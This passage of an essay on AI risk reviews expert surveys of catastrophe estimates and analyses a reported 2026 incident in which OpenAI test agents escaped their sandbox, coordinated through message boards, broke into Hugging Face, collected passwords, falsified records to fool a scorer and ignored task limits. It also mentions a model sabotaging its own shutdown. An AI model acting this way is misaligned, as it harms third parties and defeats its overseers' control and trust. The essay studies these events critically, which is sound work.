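FRI also asked about a far worse event, in which AI led to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. So an expert's estimate can change about fivefold depending on how fast they think AI is improving. But by the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics', and disagreement about speed can probably explain only a small part of that gap.

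Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, got higher estimates from another panel. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

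The answers of FRI's experts, by contrast, imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031 of an event with only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians. The question format may also have affected the answers. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to divide their probability among five levels of harm, with catastrophe the highest, so an expert who had no idea and divided it evenly would give catastrophe 20 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures describe what experts believe, not how often such events would happen.

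### The worried disagree with each other

In August 2020, 75 of 135 researchers at leading organisations for AI safety and governance answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated how likely each of several explanations was. One was Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In two others, people lost influence to many AI systems with the wrong goals, either suddenly or gradually. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse.

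The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and it was 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave it a probability of 70 per cent or more, while nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. The median respondent put half the total probability on the three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take over. So even specialists who expected a catastrophe didn't necessarily expect it to come from losing control of AI.

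They weren't very sure of their answers either, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). More than two thirds had lowered their estimate of how likely Bostrom's scenario was since entering the field, though some may have done so because other disasters now seemed more likely to come first.

A survey in February 2026 found a similar spread. The 59 respondents were attending a summit for leading figures in work on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause, was 25 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and a quarter of the group gave 14 per cent or less. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, which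 makes the wide range more surprising.

Some attendees also meant different things by disempowerment. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans had died out but human preferences still shaped events. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent, but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment and thought this might not be bad. On average, the attendees wanted the field to put slightly less of its effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and considerably more into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

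### What laboratory staff and academics told interviewers

Field also interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the companies building the most advanced models, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 20 of the 25 ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason was that faster AI research would make every other AI risk arrive sooner. Many also feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it, a fear similar to Wiener's in 1960.

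The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be taken as representative of AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, though the team did ask participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. Interviews like these are more useful for learning people's reasons than for measuring how common their views are.

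Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but academics doubted explosive growth more than laboratory staff did. Most laboratory staff saw a fairly clear path to automated research through models that can write code and work alone for longer, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student thought language models couldn't produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

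Both groups had explanations for the difference. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and remembers decades of broken promises about AI. One said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate.

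### Networks, incentives and the certainty trough

The studies show how closely connected many of the worried researchers are. ERA paid for Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. MATS, another programme that trains AI safety researchers, paid for the interviews and supplied some of the contacts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for FRI's 2023 project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

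These connections don't show that anyone is wrong, and people often join such programmes because they are already worried. But agreement among people who learned the same arguments from the same teachers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who each reached the conclusion alone. Sceptics influence each other too. FRI found that for both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds.

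Explanations based on employers and money are harder to test because they fit almost any result. A critic can attribute both worry and calm among laboratory staff to their companies' interests. Similarly, an unworried professor may fear ridicule, and a worried one may want a grant for safety research. All of these motives probably exist, but pointing them out doesn't show who is right about AI.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his book on nuclear missile guidance, that the people who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy were uncertain because they knew the weak points in that knowledge. Managers and users one step away, who saw mostly the finished results, were much more confident. Uncertainty rose again among outsiders and people committed to rival weapons. He called this dip in uncertainty the "certainty trough". If AI is similar, the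 people who build and test advanced models should be less sure than other AI researchers that these models can be controlled.

Some of the evidence fits. In Field's survey, safety researchers rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, while academics and people in industry averaged close to neutral. The specialists surveyed in 2020 also had little confidence in their own estimates. But firmly rejecting an idea also shows certainty, and an average near neutral could come from people who are unsure or from an even split between firm supporters and opponents. No one asked other researchers to rate their confidence on the same scale as the specialists.

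The interviews fit less well, because laboratory staff, who were closest to the technology, seemed more certain than academics about where it was heading. They may have been sure that AI would become powerful but unsure that anyone could control it. Field and colleagues didn't measure the two separately.

Surveys of the public give mixed support to MacKenzie's idea about outsiders. In the University College London comparison, the British public was less convinced than researchers that AI's benefits at least balance its risks, which fits the idea. But in FRI's 2026 survey, the public thought a serious AI accident was much less likely than experts did. A better test would put the same question about control to people who train advanced models, people who build products with them and people who do neither, and ask how sure they are of their answers.

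## July to December 2026: agents leave their test environments and laboratory staff speak out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced it had caught and contained a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. It didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

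OpenAI had been testing how well several models could break into software, and had intended each agent to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this without being told to.

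OpenAI took much longer to notice the agents than to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people handling it didn't know what those messages meant, so they repaired the service and testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) partly blamed the breach on several such signs that the company had missed or not acted on.

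OpenAI had an off switch all along, but for eight days it didn't know that it needed to use it. Wiener described a similar problem in 1960, when he compared people in charge of fast machines to a patient with healthy muscles who can't sense where his body is.

Other companies reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a comparable case in early August, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

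Whether the July break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew about them, so it regained control fairly easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found in February that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but it used the term for a much worse event. Containment had still clearly failed, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

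### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

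Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible to solve honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, which METR found to be a less common reason. In either case the agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack gained them nothing because the scorer didn't check their methods.

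None of this looks like hatred of people or a wish for power. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Samuel would probably have felt vindicated, since he had insisted that a machine has no will of its own. But Wiener and Omohundro had warned that a machine could do harm without being hostile, by pursuing an ordinary goal by means nobody wanted.

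Hibbard and Melanie Mitchell had both thought that a very intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an order. The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them did understand the limits of their task but ignored them. One noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then carried on after another agent gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Others with the same training refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

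Bostrom's treacherous turn had given researchers a reason to look for clumsy attempts at deception. The July agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR checked contained small false entries, mostly made to test the technique. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scoring program. That is some comfort, but people rely on such programs to measure what a model can do, so an agent that fools the program misleads them too.

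METR took no payment for the investigation, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had marked any omission important to its conclusions.

### Bad test design or a deeper problem

Much in OpenAI's own account supports people who blame security and test design. The company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It also didn't run its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI later found that this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

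The choice of tasks made things worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven. Those seven might never find one another, in which case there would be no joint attack, or one of them might set up a message board and draw in others.

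Other findings suggest that better security would not be enough. Cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, so the training was probably rewarding behaviour OpenAI didn't want. The repairs in early July barely slowed the agents down. On the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, the agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.

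Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that machines with ordinary goals would acquire resources in this way, but he had no example as clear as this one. However, these were hacking tests, in which collecting passwords is a normal step, so the behaviour is much weaker evidence of what a model would do if asked to keep a company's accounts.

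The two explanations are compatible, because weak security explains how the agents got out and training explains why they tried. People may worry more about one or the other depending on whether they were relying on containment or on design. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, had argued in 2025 that a clever system can do only what its access allows. In July the agents extended their own access, which is the hardest case for that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI hadn't followed their advice, because it gave powerful agents a shared service with a route to the internet and didn't watch them closely.

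Experiments could show how much each cause matters. Researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, or tell it that it may stop and report that a task is impossible. If the attacks then ceased, the tests would be the main cause. Researchers could also train a new model with all of OpenAI's repairs and put it in situations its engineers hadn't thought of. If it overstepped its limits about as often as the old one, fixing faults one at a time would not be enough. An even more useful experiment would measure whether stronger models overstep more or less often with the same safeguards.

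METR has asked companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including the agents' motives and how training produced them. Its own investigation in August couldn't do all of this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the earlier incidents in training. According to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed further cases in September, including one in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to disregard its normal constraints. Such cases are evidence of a deeper problem only if they happened after the repairs, with the new safeguards running.

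### The letter, the resignation and the numbers

In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes it as a call for a mechanism to slow AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes it as a request for the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. A person could easily support having such a mechanism without wanting a slowdown yet. The letter helps fill a gap, since ESPAI had reached few people at these companies. It shows that more than 1,000 of them were willing to say publicly that the pace might have to change, but not what share of staff agreed.

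On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, who had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

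Hubinger and Christiano made different claims, though many readers probably took them for one warning. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction, which he could believe even if people had every existing system firmly under control. Christiano was talking about losing control soon, which people might survive, and the phrase "meaningful risk" could mean 2 per cent or 20. Neither said that people had already lost control for good. The July incident shows that one company's control had failed for several days. Someone with Weizenbaum's views could find that alarming and still think extinction very unlikely.

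Coxon's deadline, "by the end of the decade", is also only about four years away, while Hubinger's figure covers the next ten. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, 3 or 4 percentage points would fall before the decade ends. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come later, when systems are stronger, which would make the risk for this decade even lower.

Hubinger's estimate is also much more pessimistic than the 10 per cent median in the latest ESPAI results. That median has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), blurred the difference between extinction and loss of power when he described the surveyed researchers' median view as something like a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all".

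### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay published on 12 September. He wrote that the agents in the July incident "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective". He thought a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months if AI kept accelerating without enough safeguards.

Amodei wanted companies to keep developing AI until their models approached dangerous capabilities, and then to slow down or pause until the safeguards were good enough. Outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees would check that each company kept to common standards. He thought government regulation would work best but would take too long to wait for. He also wanted democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments while keeping as large a lead over them as possible. The second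 aim makes the first harder, because a rival has less reason to accept a slowdown that is meant to keep it behind.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed shared safety standards and said it would need the US government's help to coordinate with other countries. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) counts Elon Musk of xAI among those who joined the call. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already proposed in July that laboratories submit their most powerful models to a standards body for testing before release. President Trump rejected new limits two days after the essay appeared.

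Agreeing with such an essay commits a company to little, but after the July incident OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its newest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, still thought the proposals were too weak. He argued that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's decisions, and that any of them could stop on its own.

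Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, as giving two reasons why they don't: commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead. Every company could sincerely hold that belief at once, which is the trap Tegmark had described in 2023. Irving argued that a company may call its own choice a trap because the choice is profitable.

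Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their advanced models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The requirement would be useful if a company built a system without a reliable off switch, but it would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's problem was a lack of timely information.

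### What the sceptics answered

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought the warnings overlooked the difficulty of the physical work needed to kill everyone. Software can break into other software, he argued, but this physical work often fails even when experts do it. He compared it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the model collapse, and said that if biology were easy to engineer, designing drugs would be easy too. He also noted that descriptions of chemical weapons have been public for years, yet laws and controls on supplies keep such weapons rare.

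Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much more intelligent machine might trick people into doing the physical work. Nate Soares thought it might use automated laboratories, or robots that can build more robots. Neither reply addresses Xing's point about how often such work fails, and people tricked by a machine would face the same controls on supplies as anyone else. But Soares was imagining a machine that could invent methods people haven't thought of. Xing called such appeals "handwaving" and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone based laws on them.

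Xing's argument is a good reason to give extinction a lower probability than loss of control. It is a much weaker reason to doubt loss of control itself, because the July agents did all their damage without acting on anything physical. A system that never used a laboratory could badly hurt people who depend on computers for money, electricity and water.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be open to disproof by evidence. Predictions of extinction often fail this test. If people are still here in 2036, Hubinger can say that he always thought survival more likely. Amodei's forecast about the internet has a similar problem, since it assumes that companies don't add enough safeguards. If they add some and nothing happens, he can credit the safeguards, and his critics can say that the danger was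 never real.

However, the broader theory behind the warnings makes predictions that people can check sooner. It implies that capable agents will sometimes break rules to reach a goal, even if nobody programmed them to. In 2026 several companies found agents doing that. Khlaaf's standard also applies to reassuring claims, such as the claim that people will notice failures in time. The evidence for that claim in July was mixed, since Hugging Face caught the intruders within days but OpenAI took longer to notice what its own agents were doing.

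Khlaaf pointed out that operators keep nuclear facilities separate from the public internet, which makes it harder for an AI agent to reach the controls. But she also warned that using current models to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, as Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported in November. She is more worried about people relying on unreliable software for important work than about the software taking control.

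According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, because it will decide what information people see. Rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow might make this worse, so his point counts against some ways of slowing AI down, but it doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. His case against a takeover still relies on his older argument that engineers will build in the right limits, which is harder to defend now that agents have knowingly ignored their limits. He could answer that those agents were language models, which he had called unsafe in 2023, and not the kind of machine he proposes.

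In the same collection of expert opinions as Khlaaf's warning, Kapoor expected AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over people who defend computer systems, who need time to adapt. This fits his view of AI as a normal technology that institutions catch up with.

Other dismissals were less careful. Brad Gerstner, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, called the fears complete nonsense. He stands to lose money if investors take them seriously, and Anthropic's employees may gain influence if people do, but neither incentive shows whether the fears are justified.

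### One poll with two headlines

Between 1 and 9 October, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The headline of Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* said that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of advanced systems. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* said that more than half wanted to ease off. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) said that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

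All three were describing the same answers. In the poll, 39.2 per cent wanted to slow down, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups can reasonably be combined, giving 54.9 per cent, because someone who wants a pause would presumably prefer slower development to the current speed. The percentages fit a total of 102 answers, so "more than half" means 56 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half.

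The share is well above the 34 per cent who preferred slower progress in the ESPAI round of December 2024. The events of 2026 probably changed some minds, but the two surveys are too different to measure the change.

More than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, about the same share as in ESPAI. Asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 per cent chose AI systems with the wrong goals. The last figure is higher than the 4 to 14 per cent who raised something like loss of control in the University College London survey, probably in part because the Cybernews respondents chose from a list.

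Nearly two thirds also found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As in the 2022 survey of language researchers, "plausible" can mean almost any probability above zero. About a quarter of respondents thought AI could already improve itself, and 22.3 per cent thought AGI had arrived, while 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

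Palisade Research, whose experiments had found a model sabotaging its own shutdown, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading laboratories. It had published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the series. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

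Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-placed people hold these views and remain in their jobs, but even publishing all 22 wouldn't show what the average employee thinks.

In November the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* put a more precise question to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that it asked about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low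 and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. In a survey that accepts only numbers, this group would have to guess or not reply.
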